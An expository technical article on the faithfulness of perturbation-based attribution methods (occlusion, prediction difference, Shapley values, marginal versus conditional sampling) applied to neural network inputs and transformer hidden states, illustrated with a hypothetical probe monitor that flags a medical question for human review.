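# Faithfulness of perturbation-based attribution for neural network hidden states

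## What an attribution claims about a network

Perturbation-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network computed in a single case. An analyst removes part of the network's input or intermediate results, reruns the rest of the computation and records how much the output changes. The analyst treats the size of that change as the removed part's contribution to the output. Researchers have long used these methods on images and tabular data, and now also use them on language models, where the removed part can be a word or a piece of the model's internal state. The methods are useful only to the extent that their results are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what the network computes.

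In a hypothetical example, a company runs a chat assistant with a monitor, a small detector that reads the assistant's internal state and flags conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. A user asks, "Can I stop my blood thinners before the surgery on Friday?" The monitor gives the conversation a score of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.80, so it goes to a human reviewer. The reviewer wants to know which part of the assistant's internal state caused the flag. It might be the part that represents the drug, the surgery, or something irrelevant to the stakes, such as the question mark.

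### Layers, positions and hidden states

For attribution, a trained network is treated as a function. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) write it as $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$, which takes a list of $d$ numbers and returns one score that is compared with a threshold to reach a decision. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, so it gives one such function per token. The network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The layers after any point in the chain also form a function, whose input is the hidden state at that point. A method built to remove pixels can therefore also remove parts of a hidden state.

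The transformer, the usual design for language models, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces the token at each position with a vector called an embedding. Every layer then updates the vector at every position in two steps. An attention block gathers information from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward block processes each position separately. Both blocks add their result to what was already there. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, layer $l$ does this at position $i$:

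$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\leq i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The vector $x_i^l$ is a hidden state, which is the transformer's activations at one layer and one token position. The residual stream is the running sum at a position, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies "residual stream" to the hidden state itself, but it is easier to keep the terms separate and call the stream's value at a given layer a hidden state. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a conversation of a thousand tokens produces 96,000 hidden states, and in large models each can hold tens of thousands of numbers.

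In the standard design, information moves from one position to another only through attention, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. Suppose the assistant has 40 layers and the monitor reads the hidden state after layer 20 at the last token of the message. Anything "surgery" contributed to the score must have reached that token's position through attention in the first 20 layers. If the reviewer edits the state at "surgery" after layer 10, the score may change. The same edit after layer 20 cannot change the score, because there is no attention block between the edit and the monitor. The assistant's reply may still change, since layers 21 to 40 read the edited state.

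### What a probe is

The monitor in this case is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

To train it, someone collects hidden states from conversations that people have labelled high-stakes or ordinary, then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels. The language model stays fixed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from a layer's activations.

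*Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's success shows a correlation between hidden states and a property. It doesn't show that the model uses the property in its predictions, because the probe is trained without reference to the task the model performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that a probe can train successfully on activations that have no causal connection to the output. A probe that monitors conversations may therefore correctly flag one as high-stakes by reading a trace in the hidden state that has no influence on the assistant's reply.

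### Attribution and removal

An attribution is a number that represents how much one part of an input or hidden state contributed to a chosen output. Removal is any operation that makes a part unavailable to the network, usually by replacing its value. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify the logic of removal with John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that differ only in whether some factor is present. They find the same principle in 26 published explanation methods.

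Anyone who computes an attribution by removal has to make three choices:

1. What to remove. The reviewer could take out the whole hidden state at one position, a single unit (one of the numbers in it), or a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. A unit is less natural a part than it looks. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust the weight matrices to match and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was, so nothing in the architecture makes the individual axes meaningful. Neurons inside a feed-forward block are a better candidate, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately and this ties the computation to those axes.
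2. What to put in its place. A network with a fixed number of inputs cannot run with a hole in it. Something has to fill the gap: zeros, an average over many conversations, or the hidden state from some other message.
3. Which output to measure. The monitor's score is one candidate. The probability that the assistant begins its reply with "No" is another, and the layer-20 edit described above shows how completely the two can come apart.

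Covert and colleagues also name three choices, though slightly different ones: how a method removes features, what model behaviour it analyses and how it summarises the results of many removals as one number per feature. Their framework starts from inputs whose features are already separate, such as a patient's age. A hidden state has no ready-made list of features, so how to divide it into parts should be treated as a separate choice.

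### Different changes, different answers

An attribution describes the effect of one specified change. Two attributions can disagree about the same part of the same network on the same input and both be right, because they describe different changes. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives a toy example. A moving company uses a model that reads two yes-or-no entries, whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. The model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0, so the lifting entry has no effect. Among the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women, none of whom lift well.

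For a man who lifts well and has a score of 1, the contribution attributed to the entry "male" is his score minus the average score after the replacement.

| What replaces "male" | Average score afterwards | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Not male", every time | 0 | 1 |
| Either value with equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The entry of a random applicant | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The entry of a random applicant who lifts well | 1 | 0 |

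Merrick and Taly report the 0.5 and the 0.1 as the outputs of two published methods; the other two rows come from the same arithmetic. All four figures are correct. The first measures what would happen if the applicant were a woman. The third is small because nine applicants in ten are men, so the replacement usually changes nothing. The zero is the right answer for someone who already knows that the applicant lifts well and wants to know what his sex adds to a forecast of the score. All the good lifters are men, so it adds nothing, even though the model decides on sex alone.

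Writers on the subject often phrase such questions as "why this rather than that?" According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the question implied by one widely used family of attributions is why the model produced this output rather than its average output. The paper warns that there may be no real case with the average output. This is true of the hiring model, which returns only 0 or 1 but has an average output of 0.9.

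Merrick and Taly regard the kind of replacement in the last row as a faulty simulation of absence, because the kept entry can reveal the removed one. Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, does not rank the options and calls each "the right answer to a different question", with the choice depending on who is asking and why. Both positions seem defensible for the hiring model, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses sex should not accept the zero. The reviewer of the flagged conversation faces the same choice. The reviewer could ask why the score is 0.93 rather than what it would be with that position set to zero, or rather than what it would be had the user asked about dinner on Friday, and probably cares more about the second question.

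In practice, methods disagree a lot. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. They hold that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. But an attribution can also be an inaccurate answer to the question it was computed to answer. Methods that average over random replacements often use only a small sample and, as Merrick and Taly complain, give no margin of error. If two analysts make the same three choices and still get different numbers, at least one of the numbers is inaccurate.

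### Gradients

Gradient methods estimate the importance of parts of a hidden state without removing them. The gradient of the monitor's score gives the rate at which the score would change if each number in the hidden state changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all these rates, whereas removal needs a new run for every part. But people usually want to know what happens when a part is removed, which is a large change. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, note that the gradient approximates this effect well only if the network behaves almost linearly over that distance. Networks often don't meet this condition. The squeezing function $\sigma$ in a probe flattens near its ends, so at a score of 0.999 its slope is about 0.001 and every part of the hidden state receives a tiny gradient, even one whose removal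 would bring the score below the threshold. Gradients in deep networks can also be erratic. Samek and colleagues show an image classifier successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changes much faster than the score does. Integrated gradients, a popular remedy, adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. This helps with the flat regions but again requires choosing what to compare with.

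### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed formal definition. Faithfulness is somewhat easier to define for an attribution, which should reflect what the network actually computes rather than what looks plausible.

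Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. A heat-map that highlighted "blood thinners" and "surgery" would satisfy most reviewers, but if the probe were responding to the question mark, the heat-map would be plausible and false. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and trusts the explanation attached to it. Checking whether people work better with the explanations doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would perform better because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, even though every highlight misstates what the model did.

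An attribution's faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. If the model flags a text by mistake, a faithful attribution should show the bad reason for the flag. An attribution that pointed instead to the words a sensible person would have worried about would hide the fault. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out grading attributions against human labels of what should have mattered.

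Stability, meaning that similar inputs receive similar attributions, is closer to faithfulness, and researchers use it as evidence. This assumes that a model's reasoning is similar when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg find this more useful for catching an unfaithful method than for certifying a faithful one. A method that returned the same heat map for every conversation would be perfectly stable but worthless. And if changing one word switches the network to a different computation, a faithful attribution should change sharply too.

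They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs and train models with attribution in mind, break faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement requires that the attributions predict, within a stated tolerance, what interventions on the model do. Validity requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states those interventions create. The second condition suits their own product, whose training includes masked inputs, but it is hard for ordinary language models to meet because nobody trains them with stretches of the hidden state set to zero. Still, the distinction shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that zeroing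 the state at "surgery" takes the monitor's score from 0.93 to 0.41. An attribution of 0.52 satisfies agreement automatically because it is the measured drop. But the network may never have produced the zeroed state by itself, so its response to that state may tell the reviewer nothing about how it arrived at 0.93.

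## How occlusion and prediction-difference scores are computed

The simplest kind of removal covers part of the input with a fixed value. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find out whether an image classifier had located the object in a photograph or was relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph, ran the classifier at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. Written as an attribution, the score of a patch $P$ is

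$$a_P(x) = f(x) - f(x_{P \leftarrow g})$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability for the intact image and $x_{P \leftarrow g}$ is the same image with the patch filled in grey. This is occlusion. A positive score means that the probability fell when the square covered the patch, and a negative score means that it rose.

In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. They also measured how the square changed the total activity of one feature map, a grid of units that apply the same filter all over the image. They chose the map in the fifth layer that responded most strongly to the intact photograph. For a picture of a car, that map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive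 to the wheel. The most active part of a network's internal state is therefore not always the part the output depends on.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a version that sets one input number at a time to zero. They show that the resulting score equals the input multiplied by an average gradient:

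$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x_{[x_i=\alpha x_i]}\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ moves input $i$ from zero to its actual value while the other inputs stay fixed. The average covers this whole range, so occlusion can show a large effect even when the gradient at the actual input is close to zero, as it is when a monitor's score is 0.999. But the result depends on what zero represents. Zeiler and Fergus subtract each pixel's average value before the image enters the network, so zero means an average colour. In a data set that stores black as zero, setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing, so the pixel scores zero however the network uses black pixels.

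### Averaging over replacement values

Instead of committing to one replacement, an analyst can ask what the classifier would predict if it didn't know the feature. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko took this approach in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). They compare $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of class $c$ given the whole input, with $p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$, the probability given everything except feature $i$. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, list the three ways they proposed to obtain the second number:

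1. Mark the feature as unknown. Only a few kinds of classifier accept such an input.
2. Retrain the classifier without the feature. This is far too expensive for a deep network with many inputs. It also produces a different classifier, which may have learned to get the same information from somewhere else.
3. Keep the classifier, try every value the feature could take and average the predictions.

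The third method gives the prediction difference its formula:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(x_i = v \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i},\, x_i = v)$$

Each possible value $v$ is weighted by its probability given the other features. That probability is hard to model when there are many features, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko substitute $p(x_i = v)$, the value's overall frequency in the data. This substitution, called marginal sampling, treats the feature as independent of the others.

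They then compare the two probabilities on a logarithmic scale. The odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the weight of evidence is

$$\text{WE}_i(c \mid x) = \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

The unit is the bit, and each bit stands for a doubling of the odds.

Suppose a classifier sorts messages into high-stakes and ordinary, and one of its inputs records whether the message names a drug. A message does name one, and the classifier gives "high-stakes" a probability of 0.9. With that entry switched to "no" and everything else unchanged, the probability would be 0.4. Among all messages, 40% name a drug. Averaging gives

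$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

The odds are 9 with the entry known and 1.5 with it unknown. The weight of evidence is $\log_2(9/1.5) = \log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits.

Occlusion with a fixed "no" would give $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, while averaging over replacements lowers the probability by only 0.3. For a yes-or-no feature that is present, the averaged difference always equals the occlusion score times the chance that a random replacement is "no", here $0.6 \times 0.5$. Common features therefore score low. If 95% of messages named a drug, the averaged probability would be 0.875 and the weight of evidence 0.36 bits, although the classifier would respond to the entry as before. The entry "male" in the hiring model scored low for the same reason.

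The logarithmic scale also affects which features come out on top. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 is worth 0.58 bits, and a fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 is worth 3.32 bits, although the second is about a hundred times smaller as a difference in probability. At exactly 0 or 1 the logarithm of the odds is infinite, so the method first applies the Laplace correction

$$p \leftarrow \frac{pN + 1}{N + K}$$

with $N$ training examples and $K$ classes. In the drug example $N$ would be large and $K$ is 2, so the correction changes almost nothing. It matters more for a confident classifier with many classes. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. There the correction turns a probability of 1 into 0.9992, and the fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 shrinks from 3.32 bits to about 1.03.

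### What the sign means

A positive weight of evidence means the feature supports the class, because the classifier assigns the class a lower probability when the feature is unknown. A negative weight means the feature counts against the class. With two classes, the weights are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the drug entry scores +2.58 bits for "high-stakes" and −2.58 bits for "ordinary".

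A negative score can be harder to interpret when there are many classes. Zintgraf and colleagues show a photograph of a cockatoo that a network labels correctly. The bird's face supports the label, but parts of its body count against it. They attribute this to the body's resemblance to the second-ranked class, white wolf. Class probabilities have to sum to one, so a region can lower the probability of "cockatoo" merely by raising that of "white wolf".

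The same paper separates the two effects by also computing maps for the network's raw class scores, before the step that turns them into probabilities. The top three classes for one photograph of an elephant were all kinds of elephant. Their raw scores produced similar maps because the same features identify all three. The maps for their probabilities differed, and showed that the network used the ears to tell the three classes apart. Raw scores are therefore better for finding what makes the network respond to elephants, and probabilities are better for finding why it predicted one kind rather than the other two.

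### The sliding-window algorithm

Zintgraf and colleagues adapted the method to image networks with two changes. They expected a network to be robust to one missing pixel, so they removed square patches. And because neighbouring pixels predict one another, they drew the replacement values from a model that takes the surrounding pixels into account, which is conditional sampling. Their algorithm runs as follows:

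1. Place a window of 10 by 10 pixels, the inner patch, on the image, and an outer patch of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw new values for all the pixels in the window together, given the pixels that lie in the outer patch but not in the window.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability of the chosen class. Repeat the draw and the run until there are 10 probabilities, then average them.
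4. Compute the weight of evidence from the original probability and this average. Add it to a running total for every pixel in the window.
5. Move the window and repeat until it has occupied every possible position. Then divide each pixel's total by the number of windows that covered it.

The draws come from a multivariate normal distribution, which needs only the average value of each pixel in a patch and the covariance between each pair of pixels. In *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the work, Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) estimated these from about 25,000 ImageNet patches. For marginal sampling, they filled the window with the same region from other images.

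An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 window positions, so at 10 samples per window, one map takes about 462,000 runs of the classifier. On a graphics processor, this averaged 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG. The 2016 version used 20 samples per window and took between half an hour and five hours. Zintgraf and colleagues cut the number to 10 because they saw no significant difference with more.

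Ten samples still give only a rough estimate for any one window. If the probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of about 0.06. Averaging over windows removes much of this noise for a pixel in the middle of the image, which belongs to 100 windows, but not for a corner pixel, which belongs to only one. The published maps have no error bars, the omission that Merrick and Taly criticize.

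The window size also affects what the scores measure. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the signs in the single-pixel maps were hard to interpret. Larger windows gave smoother maps until the maps blurred, and the smooth maps were not simply averages of the fine ones. Ancona and colleagues found a similar dependence with grey squares. Their maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

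### How good the evidence was

Zintgraf and colleagues supported their method almost entirely with pictures. They chose the main examples from a small set of images to show a range of behaviour, and described them as quite representative. An appendix adds 34 randomly chosen images, each next to a gradient map. They argue that conditional sampling is better than marginal sampling because its maps concentrate more closely on the object, such as an ostrich or a saxophone. This argument relies on how plausible the maps look. If a network recognised ostriches partly by the grassland behind them, a faithful map would spread into the background.

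They also applied the method to brain scans from 100 people with HIV and 70 healthy people, using a logistic regression that distinguished the two groups with 69.3% accuracy in cross-validation. They claimed no medical validity for the results. This was the one experiment that allowed a much stricter check, because a logistic regression computes its log odds as a weighted sum of its inputs, so the weights determine exactly how much replacing any part of the scan would change the log odds. They instead compared their maps with a plot of the raw weights, and preferred their own because they were less scattered and specific to each patient. The second reason has some merit, since raw weights don't show what an individual scan contributed. The first concerns only how the maps look, and Ancona and colleagues warn against judging attributions this way because people favour maps that match their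 own expectations.

The paper shows that the algorithm runs on large networks and produces readable maps, and the algorithm's scores do measure the effect of the replacements it makes. However, the paper does not measure whether the highlighted pixels matter more to the network than the ones left blank.

### What removing one part at a time misses

Occlusion and prediction difference both remove one part at a time, restoring it before removing the next. The resulting scores can be badly wrong when parts work together. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) shows this with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still 1 because the other value is enough to determine it. Both values therefore score zero, even though the result depends entirely on them.

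A better model of the replacement would not help, because the other value keeps the output at 1 whatever fills the gap. The same thing could be happening with the flagged message about blood thinners. If mentioning either a drug or an operation is enough to trigger the monitor, the score stays high when "blood thinners" is removed and when "surgery" is removed. The reviewer would see two zeros and might look for the cause elsewhere in the message, such as in the question mark. Both zeros are correct measurements of the effect of removing one phrase, but they don't show that neither phrase matters.

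AND fails in the opposite direction. If the output is 1 only when both features are present, replacing either with 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. Each feature scores the full effect of 1, so the scores add up to 2 when the output has only moved by 1. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give a slightly richer example, a classifier that scores a scene as a study room:

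$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

With all three objects present, the output is 5. Removing the book reduces it to 0, and removing either the desk or the lamp reduces it to 3. The occlusion scores are therefore 5, 2 and 2. They add up to 9 because occlusion counts the joint effect of 2 once for each object.

Trained networks can also behave roughly like the OR case, with the redundancy spread over many pixels. Ancona and colleagues used occlusion and integrated gradients, which changes all the inputs together, to explain a digit classifier's response to a handwritten zero. Occlusion gave little weight to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while integrated gradients gave it a lot. When they deleted pixels in the order ranked by each method, occlusion's ranking had more effect at first, but integrated gradients' ranking had more after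 about 20 pixels. They suggest that each pixel in the empty middle matters little on its own because the others carry the same information, but deleting several together lowers the score.

They also checked how well the sum of single-feature scores predicted the effect of removing those features together. For occlusion, the match got worse in every experiment as the number of features removed grew. It was close for sets of all sizes only where the network behaved almost linearly, as a shallow film-review classifier did.

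### Shapley values

An analyst who suspects that two particular parts are redundant can simply remove both at once. Without such a suspicion, the systematic answer is to look at every combination. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, does this. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the network's output when only the features in the subset $S$ keep their values and replacements fill the rest. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

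$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. Sarpong and Commey explain that the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are added one by one in random order. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders.

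The OR and AND cases each have two features, which can be added in two orders. With 0 as the replacement, the first feature added under OR changes the output by 1, and the second adds nothing. Under AND, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each feature comes first in one order and second in the other, so its average score is 1/2 in both cases.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead average over replacement values, with 0 and 1 equally likely. With both values hidden, the expected result of OR is 3/4, so the two features split the remaining 1/4 and get 1/8 each. For AND, the expected result is 1/4, so they split 3/4 and get 3/8 each.

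| Function and replacement | Total change when both features return | Removing one at a time, score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, replaced by 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| AND, replaced by 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR, replaced by 0 or 1 with equal chance | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| AND, replaced by 0 or 1 with equal chance | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

In every row, the two Shapley values add up to the total change. This is one of four conditions that Shapley used. The others are that features with identical effects get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. Štrumbelj and Kononenko restate his theorem that only the Shapley value meets all four. In the study-room example, the book gets its own 3 plus a third of the joint effect, or 3.67. The desk and the lamp get 0.67 each, and the total is again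 5.

Deng and colleagues treat this as a matter of faithfulness. One of their principles is that the shares of a joint effect must add up to exactly that effect, which Shapley values satisfy and occlusion violates. The principle is reasonable for dividing up credit, but the occlusion score of 5 is the actual effect of removing the book, while the Shapley value of 3.67 doesn't describe the result of any single removal. Shapley values are also identical for OR and AND when the replacement is 0, so the reviewer can't use them to tell whether removing one phrase would be enough to lower the monitor's score. The reviewer can tell from the occlusion scores, which are 0 for OR and 1 for AND.

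The other drawback is that exact Shapley values need the output for all $2^d$ subsets of features. Splitting the blood-thinner message into its eleven words and the question mark gives 4,096 subsets, while occlusion needs 13 runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, analysts sample random orders of the features. The estimates are right on average, but halving their typical error takes four times as many orders.

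Sampling orders does not determine how to compute $v(S)$, and Shapley values depend more on the choice of replacement than occlusion does. Occlusion replaces one part of a message and leaves the rest intact. In a random order, a part is as likely to be added early, when most of the others are still replaced with filler, as late, so about half of the texts used to compute a Shapley value are more than half filler.

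## When features may be sampled independently, and what conditional sampling changes

Marginal sampling ignores the kept parts of an input, while conditional sampling draws values that fit them. Write $x_K$ for the kept parts, $v$ for a possible value of the removed part and $f(v, x_K)$ for the network's output with that value filled in. The conditional average minus the marginal average is then

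$$\sum_v \big[p(v \mid x_K) - p(v)\big]\, f(v, x_K)$$

If the removed part is independent of the kept parts, the bracket is zero for every value, and the averages agree for any network. If it isn't independent, the averages differ for some functions but may still agree for a particular network. They agree when the network ignores the removed part, or when the output is affine in the removed part (a constant plus a multiple of $v$) and the kept parts don't shift the mean of $v$. Otherwise, they agree only if the positive and negative terms happen to cancel.

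Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, although Rozenfeld (2024) writes in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that marginal and conditional sampling agree when features are uncorrelated. Suppose $x_1$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2 = x_1^2$. These features are uncorrelated but dependent. If $f = x_2$ and an analyst removes $x_2$ while keeping $x_1 = 0$, the average of $f$ is 2/3 under marginal sampling and 0 under conditional sampling. Zero correlation is enough to make the two methods agree when the features are jointly normal.

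Shapley values use every subset of features as the kept set, so they need all the features to be mutually independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the function $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point where all three features equal 1. The features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. When they are independent, marginal and conditional sampling both give Shapley values of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, their conditional values become $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$ (using a formula from Rozenfeld), while their marginal values stay at 2 and 3. As the correlation approaches 1, both conditional values approach 2.5.

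### When one fixed replacement equals an average

Occlusion uses a single replacement, so it matches an average only if the output at that replacement equals the average output. This holds when the output is affine in the removed part and the replacement is that part's mean, because the average of $a + cv$ is $a$ plus $c$ times the average of $v$, where $v$ is the removed part and $a$ and $c$ may depend on the kept parts. The overall mean reproduces the marginal average, and the mean given the kept parts reproduces the conditional one. For other functions, some value often reproduces the average, but it changes with the network and the kept parts, so the analyst would have to compute the average first to find it.

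Even a logistic classifier fails the condition if the output is a probability. In the earlier drug example, the classifier gave "high-stakes" a probability of 0.9 when the drug entry was "yes" and 0.4 when it was "no", and 40% of messages had a "yes". If the log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, replacing the entry with its mean of 0.4 gives the average log odds. But the resulting probability is 0.65, while the average probability is 0.6. The gap can be much larger. If $f = v^2$ and the part $v$ is always either −1 or 1, with a mean of 0, mean replacement changes the output from 1 to 0, even though the output is 1 at both values the part takes.

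Replacing a feature with its mean, unlike replacing it with zero, gives attributions that don't depend on how the data are coded. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey of 24 algorithms, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe a linear model that takes a person's height, weight and sex. With zero as the replacement, a man's sex has an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1. The mean avoids this problem, but it represents someone partly male and partly female, a case that never appears in the data.

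The survey by Chen and colleagues applies the word "unbiased" to estimators, so whether occlusion is unbiased depends on what it is supposed to estimate. An average over replacements drawn at random from the data is an unbiased estimate of the marginal average, because its errors cancel over many repetitions. Occlusion measures one substitution without sampling error, but it is generally a biased estimate of either average unless the affine condition holds. In the drug example, the fixed replacement "no" gives 0.4 on every run, while the marginal average is 0.6. A single random replacement gives 0.9 in 40% of runs and 0.4 in the rest, which averages to 0.6 although no single run gives that value. On the weight-of-evidence scale, random sampling is biased too, because the logarithm is taken after averaging and the errors no longer cancel exactly.

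### What the kept features reveal

Marginal sampling in the drug example gave "yes" a weight of 40%. Suppose the message's other features show that the user is asking about stopping something before an operation, and that 95% of messages with those features name a drug. The conditional average is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.875$$

The weight of evidence falls from 2.58 bits to 0.36, as it did for a feature present in 95% of all messages, although the network hasn't changed. The score is lower only because the rest of the message makes the entry easy to guess. With conditional sampling, a feature that is rare overall can score as low as a common one if its context makes it likely.

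Under conditional sampling, the drop in probability still equals the occlusion score times the chance of "no", but that chance depends on the other features. The drop therefore reflects both how strongly the network responds to the feature and how surprising the feature is given the others. If the other features made a drug only 5% likely, the conditional average would be 0.425 and the weight of evidence would rise to 3.61 bits.

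Zintgraf and colleagues designed their method to score a pixel highly only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from the surrounding pixels, and they regard predictable pixels as redundant. This is reasonable for finding the parts of an image that hold information their surroundings lack. It is less suitable for finding which pixels a network uses, because a network can depend heavily on a pixel that its neighbours predict perfectly.

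### A copied feature

The difference is clearest when one feature is an exact copy of another. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which does not depend on $x_2$. Here $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. When both features equal 1, the output is 1, compared with an average output of 1/2.

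| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, removing one at a time | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional, removing one at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Conditional removal of $x_1$ has no effect because $x_2$ is a copy of it, so every sample restores $x_1 = 1$. Removing $x_2$ has no effect either, so both features score zero even though the output depends entirely on $x_1$. The conditional Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. If $x_2$ comes first, conditioning on $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and adding $x_1$ changes nothing. If $x_1$ comes first, it gets the whole 1/2. The average therefore gives $x_2$ half of the credit, although the model does not use it.

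The hiring model described earlier behaves similarly. For a man who lifts well, the conditional Shapley values are 0.05 for "male" and 0.05 for the lifting entry, which the model doesn't use. The marginal values are 0.1 for "male" and 0 for the lifting entry.

### The dispute over which average to use

Lundberg and Lee, who developed the SHAP software for computing Shapley values, defined their target as the conditional average and used marginal samples to approximate it. Aas, Jullum and Løland kept that target in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (2019) and developed better approximations. Later that year, Janzing and colleagues argued that the target should be the marginal average instead.

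Janzing and colleagues start from the premise that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. They separate an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the program. Anyone can change one of these numbers and leave the others alone, even if the real characteristics always go together. Their second premise is that an attribution should describe the effect of setting inputs in this way. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $do(X_K = x_K)$ means setting the kept inputs by hand, and the expected output is

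$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_K = x_K)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_K, X_R)]$$

where $X_R$ stands for the removed inputs. They keep their natural joint distribution because setting the other inputs doesn't affect them. The right-hand side is the marginal average, so the conclusion follows if one accepts both premises. The first is hard to deny. Supporters of conditional sampling reject the second.

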